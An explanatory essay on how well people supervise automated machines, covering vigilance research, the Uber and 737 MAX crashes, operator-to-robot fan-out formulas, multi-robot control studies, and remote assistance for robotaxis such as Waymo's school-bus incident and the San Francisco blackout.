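The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her. When it recognized the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it did not brake for a full second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before it hit her. Uber had also turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

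The US National Transportation Safety Board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for lacking adequate ways to deal with complacency. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

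An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, so supervision could have worked in Tempe. But Uber made failure likely by asking one person to watch the same route night after night and giving her almost no warning before the crash.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had much less chance. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people after a faulty sensor led the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew of the first flight, Lion Air 610, countered the software more than 20 times without knowing it existed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds, although one of its own pilots had taken more than ten in a 2012 simulator test.

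The same Lion Air plane had survived a similar fault the day before, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew work out which switches to use. Boeing told airlines about the system only after the Lion Air crash, so it had not given the Lion Air pilots what they needed to supervise it. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had instructions and did cut the system's power, but the instructions didn't work in the conditions they faced, because at that speed they couldn't move the controls back by hand.

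During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Their battery also lacked the communication links that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. The crew supervised the system mostly in name, because they could refuse to fire but had almost nothing to check its classification against.

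### What helps a supervisor

A robot might grip harder and harder as a pan slips, and look normal until it drops the pan, much as the aircraft automation silently compensates for ice. Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously, so the robot should show how hard it is gripping. NASA training slides also recommend making automation's workings visible to reduce the harm when it fails.

Displays of uncertainty can also help. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Tove Helldin and colleagues, drivers who could see how confident an automated car was took over faster when they needed to, but they spent less time looking at the road, so a wrong confidence reading could have left them worse off than no reading. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), another air-traffic experiment, found a similar weakness. Highlighting possible conflicts could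 help people when the conflict-resolution system failed, but they missed more failures if the highlighting failed too. A robot's display has this problem if it depends on the same network as the robot's movements, because a network that mistakes a vase for a jug will probably also label it "jug" on the screen.

Alarms avoid the need for constant watching, though somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Bainbridge considered alarms essential for rare events. De Winter and Stanton found that drivers using automation reacted quickly to obvious signals, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, but often missed a failure of the automation when the car was moving slowly.

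It is hard to build a good alarm for a learned controller, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might go wrong. In 2025 Qiao Gu and colleagues introduced SAFE, a detector that uses signals from inside a general-purpose robot model to predict failure, including on tasks it hasn't seen before. But even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. Suppose a robot fails in 2 of 1,000 actions, and an alarm catches 90 percent of failures but also goes off in 5 percent of successful actions:

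true alarms = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

false alarms = 998 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Only about one alarm in 29 would be real, so supervisors would probably start to ignore the alarms, as some volunteers ignored the robot that kept asking about its battery.

Regular practice addresses fading skill more directly. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted simulator training to teach general ways of solving problems. Practice with failures can also reduce overreliance. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly.

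Breaks help people stay vigilant. Mackworth found that half an hour's rest, or even a telephone call, could restore performance, as could telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. Noyes lists shorter working periods among his remedies, along with amphetamines, which worked in the short term.

But with a half-hour limit on watching, each of a robot's supervisors might leave just as they had caught up with what it was doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for how the process was running. Short shifts therefore suit simple tasks that require little knowledge of what happened earlier, such as watching a robot sort parcels, better than they suit long repairs.

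Giving supervisors feedback also requires failures for them to catch, and a reliable robot has few. Airport security solves this problem by adding fake weapons to X-ray images, which keeps screeners looking and lets their managers measure what they miss. A company could insert recordings of old failures into the video feed of a person supervising a robot. Making the real robot fail on purpose would be a mistake because, as Bainbridge warned, its operators would stop trusting it.

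Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as conditions change. It may take over tasks when the operator is overloaded, or return some when the operator has too little to do. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies and found moderate average benefits: about 0.35 standard deviations for task performance, 0.30 for safety-related measures and 0.50 for workload. These rounded averages combine results from very different tasks, so they are only a rough guide. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

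Griffiths and colleagues found that people were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload or tiredness was above their own average. Handing back control at a busy moment to keep someone involved could therefore do harm. In Johnson's analysis, systems that took over when a person's performance dropped gave the least consistent benefits, and some people found them stressful.

### Supervising robots that learned their skills

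Most of the evidence on how well people supervise automation comes from planes, cars, industrial plants and computer screens. Experiments with learned robot controllers have mostly tested instead whether a person and a robot do better together during a short task. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, for example, people corrected the robot model π0.5, which failed more than nine times in ten on its own, so they had no chance to become complacent. Liang and colleagues' operators missed on-screen warnings that a robot was about to take over, but they were steering at the time rather than only watching.

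*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a 2026 study with 28 people, reported that full automation involved much less workload than manual or shared control, and that people found it easier to use. These are advantages for someone with a disability. But the older research would predict trouble after a failure under these same conditions, so measures of workload and ease of use can't show whether people would notice a failure.

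A more informative test would have people watch a capable robot for whole shifts over several weeks, with failures rare enough to be realistic. A robot that performs one action a minute and fails once in 500 would go wrong about once in an eight-hour shift. Measuring how often people caught the failures would take hundreds of shifts, which would be expensive. Companies that already supervise robots every day could measure this more cheaply from their own records.

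### A bad supervisor or a bad job?

These results are a problem for Shneiderman and others who want people to supervise robots. As a robot improves, its supervisor gets less practice and has less reason to pay attention, and so is less prepared for the failures that remain.

Making robots more reliable can still be worthwhile. The number of failures that get past the supervisor is

uncaught failures = failures × share the supervisor misses

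Suppose a robot fails 10 times in 1,000 actions and an alert supervisor misses 20 percent of the failures, so two get through. If a better robot fails twice in 1,000 actions but its bored supervisor misses 70 percent of the failures, 1.4 get through on average. The second combination is safer, but its supervisor prevents only 0.6 failures per 1,000 actions instead of eight, so the owner has less reason to keep paying a supervisor.

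Defenders of supervision reply that the job is at fault rather than the person doing it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers treat people's variability as a liability when systems actually depend on it. The third pilot on the Lion Air plane is an example, because no procedure had put him there to diagnose a hidden system. Bainbridge also blamed the design, calling it an "impossible task" to monitor a computer whose judgment is better than one's own.

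If the job is the problem, the supervisor should have real decisions to make. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) supports this. When a computer found and identified targets but pilots decided whether to release a weapon, the pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than under full automation. Supervisors can keep a decision and still have the machine's help. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified more targets correctly when they approved or vetoed a machine's choices than when they worked by hand.

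This reply is convincing when decisions are infrequent and there is time to make them. A home robot could ask its owner before using the stove, and a warehouse robot could ask before entering an aisle where people are working. The reply is less convincing when a person has to approve hundreds of similar actions a day, because they can start approving them without thinking. Giving work back to people also reduces the labor the robot saves.

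It doesn't help with failures that are over in a second, either. For these, Bainbridge said the machine must respond reliably by itself, and if it can't and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build it. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A wheeled robot can often stop and call someone, so nobody has to watch it. But this works only if the robot can detect in time that it needs help, and the Uber car sounded its warning a fifth of a second before the crash.

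## How many robots can one person supervise?

If a robot can stop and call for help, its operator can look after other robots until it does. How many depends mainly on the robot's neglect time, which is how long it works acceptably while its operator ignores it, and its interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used these to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one operator can keep working effectively. They wanted robots that make the most of human attention, and considered robots that need no people an "interesting but ultimately marginal goal".

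### Nine minutes alone, one minute of help

Suppose a robot sorts parcels alone for nine minutes and then needs a minute of help. It takes up one minute in every ten of its operator's time, so ten such robots would fill the operator's day:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

= neglect time / interaction time + 1

= 9/1 + 1 = 10

A robot that somebody steers all the time has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one.

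An operator with ten of these robots is never free, and the arrangement works only if the robots ask for help exactly a minute apart. Real requests bunch together. If they come at random, and the working and helping times vary around the same averages, a standard formula for machines that share one repairer gives these results:

| Robots | Time the operator is busy | Average wait for help | Robots working at any moment |
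|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 0.5 min | 4.3 |
| 8 | 71% | 1.3 min | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.0 min | 7.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 min | 8.8 |

Going from ten robots to fifteen adds little more than one working robot and more than doubles the wait. Even ten may be too many, because people tend to perform significantly worse when they are busy more than about 70 percent of the time, according to earlier research cited in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008).

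### Waiting in line and waiting unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell correct the fan-out formula by adding waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the parcel robots' fan-out falls from 10 to 9/2 + 1 = 5.5, so one person could look after five or six. Waiting grows with the number of robots, so a company can't measure it with three robots and assume it will be the same with thirty.

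A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Once the operator notices, they need more time to recall what the robot was doing and work out what went wrong. Cummings and Mitchell count this extra time as part of the interaction time.

They measured these delays with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. Unnoticed problems caused an average of 264 seconds of delay, compared with 35 seconds for waiting in line. In a typical case, a drone circled over its target because the operator had forgotten to give the next command. Unnoticed problems caused 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one.

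Counting waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. The reduction was smallest for software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Software that recommended schedule changes did badly because people became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are tentative. Everyone supervised four drones, so the reductions are calculations rather than observed limits.

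A reliable alert when a robot gets stuck would reduce the largest part of the waiting.

Operators can also misjudge how long to leave a robot alone. If the parcel robot can work for nine minutes but its operator checks it after three, the fan-out is only 3/1 + 1 = 4. An operator who trusts it for fifteen minutes may leave it stuck for six. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In its study, the two most common fan-out formulas overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the paper's new formula was more accurate.

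### Where performance turned down

In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight. People with 16 missiles did significantly worse, and knew less about what was going on, than people with 8 or 12. Michael Lewis's group at the University of Pittsburgh found a lower limit in a simulated search for disaster victims, where people chose the robots' paths and controlled their cameras. Performance improved from four robots to eight but got worse from eight to twelve. The missiles needed only occasional decisions, which probably explains why people could handle more of them.

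In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had eight people race to find ten targets in a maze with 18 simulated robots, more than they could use. The participants kept an average of 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way around them.

Switching between robots takes effort too. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, remembering its situation, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two should take longer as the number of robots grows. In their races, the calculated effort per interaction was about 40 percent higher when people had 4.4 robots moving than when they had 1.6. They attribute the increase to monitoring and switching, but the robots' speed also differed.

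The formula also assumes that the operator's help improves the robot's performance. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people stepped in when they thought an exploring robot needed help. Experienced operators helped it cover more ground than it would have alone, but novices made no significant difference overall. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better without anyone's help. A company that adds inexperienced supervisors may therefore pay for interventions that don't improve the robots' work.

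Newer robots, which learn their skills, can need very little of an operator's time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which describes a way to train robots with less teleoperation, measured how often a person had to help one robot during four tasks. In the most demanding task, with a test tube, the robot ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of help. Ten robots doing this task would keep one operator busy about 31 percent of the time, compared with 8.5 percent for the easiest task. These are estimates based on a single robot, and the paper warns that averages set no upper limit on how many robots need help at once or how long they wait.

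### Steering several robots as one

One person can sometimes steer two robots even when neither can be left alone. In *GHOST in the Robots*, Wei, Zaghloul and colleagues (2026) built a virtual-reality system for controlling two four-legged robots with one arm each. The operator moves one robot's arm with the left hand and the other's with the right. To carry a large box, the operator can lock the robots' positions relative to each other, so that one command moves both and the pair works much like a single two-armed robot.

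Fifteen beginners tried two tasks with this headset system and with the manufacturer's tablet controls, which needed a separate tablet for each robot. With the headset, they succeeded 1.6 times as often at handing over a soft toy and four times as often at moving a large box. Three experts also completed more of the nine tasks they were given with the headset, but all three had helped write the paper. Wei and colleagues didn't compare one person in a headset with two people steering one robot each, so the study doesn't show whether the system saves labor.

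People tend to handle robots in turn when they can't manage them as a group. In *HORUS* (2025), people who could only steer the robots directly often focused on one at a time, while those with a mixed-reality display of the whole team sent the robots to search different areas.

Software can also hold a larger group together while a person guides it. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bernard, 2025) had 20 people guide a group of simulated drones with a handle that could push back. They steered a single leader, a point that pulled on selected drones, or the center of the whole group. The handle's force showed them when a movement might break the links between drones. With this feedback, they finished faster when steering the leader and explored more ground when steering the whole group, but there was no significant difference in their time when steering the pulling point. The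 result for the leader may have another cause, because without the feedback the software also partly steered the leader, so people had less control over it.

The operator can instead control a helper that moves the group. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people had to get 25 simulated animal-like agents into a pen. They got an average of 20 in when they worked through a robot that herded the group like a sheepdog, and 10 when they steered directly.

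Fan-out is the wrong formula for robots that work together, because it treats each robot as a separate job. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption in their work on one operator with several robots. Robots that work together can need less attention than separate ones if one command moves all of them, or more if the operator has to keep them out of each other's way.

In 2023 Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker described military field exercises in which one commander deployed the largest of these groups, 100 flying and driving robots, and completed the missions. The commander's estimated workload often rose above the level they counted as overload, so the exercises are evidence that one person can command 100 robots, but not that anyone should do it for whole shifts.

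### Sharing robots among operators

Several operators can also share a fleet. If two people answer calls from all 20 parcel robots instead of looking after ten each, the average wait falls from 2.0 minutes to about 1.4, because neither sits idle while the other has a line of robots waiting. But whoever answers may know nothing about what the robot was doing. *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025) studies this arrangement for aircraft, with a team of *m* remote pilots responsible for *N* flights.

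Which operator responds to a robot's failure may also matter. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes software that learns what each operator is good at and assigns failures accordingly. Twenty people tried it in pairs, with one person beside a nursing robot and the other at a screen elsewhere.

Operators who each have their own robot still benefit from seeing what their partner sees. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) had eight pairs of people handle an emergency in a simulated nuclear plant. One person in each pair flew a drone that could detect radiation, and the other drove a robot that could turn off a valve.

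| | Same room, shared display | Different rooms, shared display | Same room, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions per trial | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 38 | 58 | 42 |

Pairs in the same room with a shared display talked the least, using about half as many words as those with separate displays. This is a reason to have remote operators work in one control room instead of at home, at least if their robots have to cooperate, unlike robots that restock shelves in different shops.

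### Drones, pavement robots, picking arms and shop shelves

Companies and journalists have given staffing figures for several kinds of robot, though most are maximums and not averages over a shift.

| Robots | Robots per operator | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Wing's delivery drones in the US | Up to 32 | Watches the flights and can make drones turn back or land |
| Kiwibot's pavement robots in 2019 | Up to 3 | Sent directions every 5 to 10 seconds |
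| Plus One Robotics' warehouse arms | Up to 50 | Marks in a picture what the arm should grasp |
| Telexistence's shop robots | About 50 | Takes over when a robot drops or misplaces a drink |

Wing's drones fly their routes themselves, so a pilot mostly watches for problems such as bad weather, which can affect many drones at once. US companies have relied on waivers to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, but a proposed federal rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine. "Flight coordinators" would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the drones by hand. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected to losing manual control. Companies with larger fleets or riskier flights would need an operating certificate and a training program, according to Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*. None of these requirements sets how many drones one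 coordinator may supervise. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under review on December 3, four days before its legal deadline.

Kiwibot's robots delivered food around the University of California, Berkeley, while operators in Colombia guided them. The operators had to send a new direction every few seconds, so they had almost no time for other robots. Starship, a larger company, says its pavement robots drive themselves about 99 percent of the time. If they needed an operator only for the other 1 percent, and nobody had to watch them cross roads, then by the basic formula one person could supervise 100 robots.

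One person can supervise many warehouse arms because each request for help is short and a delay does little harm. When Plus One's software can't detect where one parcel ends and the next begins, a remote worker marks an item in the picture rather than driving the arm. If each request takes six seconds, one person with 50 arms could handle one request from each arm every five minutes, with no time to spare.

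Telexistence's robots put drinks on refrigerated shelves in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. The news site Rest of World reported in 2025 that about 60 people in Manila supervised them around the clock for Astro Robotics. When a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a headset and uses hand controllers to pick it up. Some workers said the headset made them dizzy. The workers reportedly earned $250 to $315 a month, far less than a shop worker in Japan.

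According to the same report, people had to step in about 4 percent of the time. If that meant 4 percent of each robot's working time, two of every 50 robots would need help at any given moment, twice as many as one person could handle. The figure is probably the share of attempts to place a drink that needed help, or else the robots stand idle for much of the day.

The number of robots on one person's screen is also higher than the number each paid hour supports. If 300 robots run all week and 60 people work 40 hours each, there are 21 robot-hours for every paid hour, even if each person has 50 robots on screen while supervising. Time spent covering breaks, training and management could explain the difference.

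### Three times the robots for the same work

A company can raise its ratio of robots to operators without making the robots more capable, by slowing them down. Olsen and Wood ran their simplest robot at different speeds. At the highest speed, people kept an average of 0.89 robots moving. At a third of that speed, the average nearly tripled to 2.54, because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle. But multiplying the number of moving robots by their speed shows that the slower team covered about 5 percent less ground.

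Easier surroundings have a similar effect. Without changing the robots' software, Olsen and Wood reduced the share of the maze filled with obstacles from 35 to 22 percent, and the number of planning robots that people kept moving rose from 5.1 to 9.1. The display matters too. With the same software and the original maze, the number fell from 5.1 to 4.0 when people had to scroll around the maze on a smaller screen.

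A high ratio of robots to supervisors may also depend on help that nobody counts. A passerby may free a pavement robot from a snowbank, and a shop assistant may wipe up a spilled drink. If a company leaves those people out of its count, its robots will look more independent than they are.

A ratio of 50 robots per operator is impressive if the robots are busy and rarely fail, but a company can reach the same ratio by letting stuck robots wait. A customer comparing two companies would learn more from how much work the robots finish per hour of human help, including help from people on site. The customer would also need to know how long robots wait for help and how many failures operators miss.

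## What driverless cars show about remote supervision

Robotaxis, or taxis that drive themselves, are a large public test of machines that work alone but can call on people far away for help. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading US fleet. In February 2026 it had 3,000 cars giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars are tool-like robots that look like ordinary cars with extra sensors, and nobody sits at the wheel. Their human helpers work in offices, some across the Pacific.

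### How a car gets help

Most companies that run driverless vehicles say they use remote assistance and not remote driving. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Aurora was answering questions from Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. Waymo's reply to Markey describes what happens when one of its cars needs help:

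1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a question. It may do this even when it could safely go on without an answer.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has the right certification.
3. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. It resolves the vast majority of questions before anyone answers.
4. If the question is still open, the agent answers it or suggests a path, usually within seconds.
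5. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a question from any car.

In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to ride into that path. Agents also answer simpler questions, such as whether the car is clean. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and tow trucks.

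Other companies' systems are similar. A Motional car stops and proposes a plan, which the agent can approve or replace. May Mobility's agents can approve a maneuver that the car isn't normally allowed to make. Nuro and Amazon's Zoox also leave the final decision to the car.

Unlike supervisors, Waymo's agents don't watch any particular car, so they don't have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens. But the car has to detect when it needs help. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. An agent who only responds to requests can't prevent that unless the car requests help.

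### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash.

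Companies say their cars will ignore bad advice. Zoox, for instance, told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." That is believable when the car has its own evidence against the advice, such as sensor data showing a cyclist in the suggested path. But the Waymo car in Austin sent its query about the bus because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car had correctly stopped, and it drove on only after a person answered the query wrongly.

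A more cautious design could require a second agent to confirm a "no" before the car moves, because a mistaken "no" could kill a child, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only make the car wait briefly.

Waymo's software has also caused problems around school buses. The company issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars could slow or stop for a bus and then pass it. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the repair had worked, and said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

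### Tesla's operators can drive the car

Tesla gives its remote operators more control than the other companies do. It told Markey in a letter that they can move a car a short distance, change its destination or restart its systems. If nothing else works, an operator can drive the car, but can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less and then go no faster than 10. Tesla says this gets a badly placed car out of the way without waiting for staff or emergency workers to arrive.

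Electrek (2026) reports three crashes with a remote operator driving, two in Austin and one in Houston. In the first Austin crash, in July 2025, the operator drove a car up a curb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In the second, in January 2026, the operator hit a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In both Austin crashes, a Tesla employee on board had asked for the help, so remote driving added a risk even with someone in the car.

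Tesla had filed 22 crash reports for its robotaxis by then, so about one in seven involved remote driving. Tesla doesn't publish how far its remote operators drive, but if they drive only rarely, as it says, their crash rate per mile must be far higher than the software's. The comparison is unfair to them because they take over where the software has already failed.

Tesla may come to depend more on remote driving. NHTSA estimated in October 2026 that the company had about 1,000 robotaxis. Some are now Cybercabs, which have no controls a police officer could use to drive a stalled car to the curb.

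Waymo has a much more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

### What seven companies told a senator

Markey (2026) wrote to the companies on February 3. He asked how often people helped the cars, where those people worked, whether they could drive the cars, how long messages took, and what happened if the connection failed. He also asked about driver's licenses, drug and alcohol rules, and any crashes in which remote help played a part. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* combines the companies' letters with their answers to follow-up questions.

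| Company | Where its helpers work | Delay in one direction | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
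| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office considers these delays a serious risk, and cites the experiment in which a delay of about 300 milliseconds made remote driving worse. But that experiment tested steering, and the office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. If an agent takes five seconds to study the picture and answer, the exchange takes 5.3 seconds from a US office and 5.5 from the Philippines. The street can change a lot in either case, so the car has to check the advice again before acting on it. The longest time a car waits for an answer would be a more useful figure, but Waymo says only that the average is "a matter of seconds."

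The office also objects that about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local driver's license. Knowing US traffic law matters for a question about a school bus, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so that case is poor evidence against overseas staff.

All seven companies refused to say how often people help their vehicles. Their reasons differed:

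- Waymo called the figure a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number of requests means little, because the car resolves most of them itself.
- May Mobility said the rate changes quickly and that companies measure it differently, so comparisons could mislead.
- Nuro said that details of its operations could expose security weaknesses or private information.
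- Tesla cited trade secrets, and Aurora said only that the frequency varies.

Motional gave a partial answer, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting around such obstacles, but it doesn't show how much help they need in total.

The commercial worry is reasonable, since a rival could learn something from a falling rate of requests. The worry about misleading comparisons is a better argument for a common definition than for secrecy. In one example from Markey's letter, a former Waymo operator reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day, while Waymo had reported 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles of driving in 2020. He and the company may have been counting different things. Companies could agree to report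 how many questions a person answered per thousand miles, and how many of those answers changed what the car did.

### Forty-three cars to an agent

Waymo did disclose that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, which puts a limit on how much help its cars can be getting:

3,000 cars / 70 agents ≈ 43 cars per agent

60 minutes / 43 ≈ 1.4 minutes of an agent's time per car per hour

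This wrongly assumes that all the cars are on the road and that agents never pause. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day each. At an average of 15 to 20 miles per hour, that takes 10 to 13 hours. If about half the fleet is driving at any moment, each car could use up to 2.8 minutes of help per hour of driving. If agents are busy only 70 percent of the time, this falls to about two minutes.

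Calculating the agents' time per ride instead avoids guessing how many cars are on the road. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Spread over 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most 1.8 minutes per ride, whereas a taxi driver is busy for the whole ride.

Even so, the limit is loose. If each answer took ten seconds, agents could answer ten questions on every ride without exceeding it. The staffing figures therefore show that remote help takes little labor, but not that it is rare. They also leave out the people who clean and charge the cars, talk to passengers, and collect a car that can't move. The 70 people include the team that handles collisions, so fewer than 70 answer ordinary questions.

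Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If 70 agents still covered the fleet in October, each had about 57 cars. At February's ratio of cars to agents, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents. Waymo expects to need fewer because, it says, its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

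### Crashes compared with human drivers

A low staffing ratio is an achievement only if the cars crash no more often than people do. The best independent comparison is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers. Its researchers read reports of robotaxi crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a person would typically have reported to the police. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

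| City | Waymo's crash rate against human drivers' |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher, from a small sample |

*Rise of the machines*, the study behind these results, found that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human drivers' cars, even though a cautious robotaxi might be expected to brake suddenly and cause more of these crashes.

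The comparison has limits. Waymo's cars didn't use freeways in those years, and they often drove empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported. Researchers can't make a similar calculation for Tesla or Zoox, because only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver.

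Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026, show about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo chose the method, but it uses crash reports that the law requires and lets other researchers check its list of crashes.

This record is strong evidence that a machine can do a difficult and dangerous job without anyone steering or watching it, and without a human shape. The cars and their agents achieved it together, but an answer that takes seconds comes too late to prevent most collisions, so the software is mostly responsible for avoiding them. The agents mainly keep cars from getting stuck. The crash figures hardly measure their part of the work, because a car that blocks a street or illegally passes a school bus doesn't appear in them unless it hits something.

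### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power failure blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. So many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the street and added to the traffic jams, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power failure also disrupted mobile networks.

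Staffing for an average day doesn't help much when every car has the same problem. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds per question, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 questions arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new question takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. Even the fan-out calculation with random requests doesn't account for this, because it is based on each robot having trouble independently of the others.

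Stuck robotaxis can also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that somebody may have to free certain cars before others can move. That is difficult if the company's system treats each car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He also wants regulators to demand proof that companies could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

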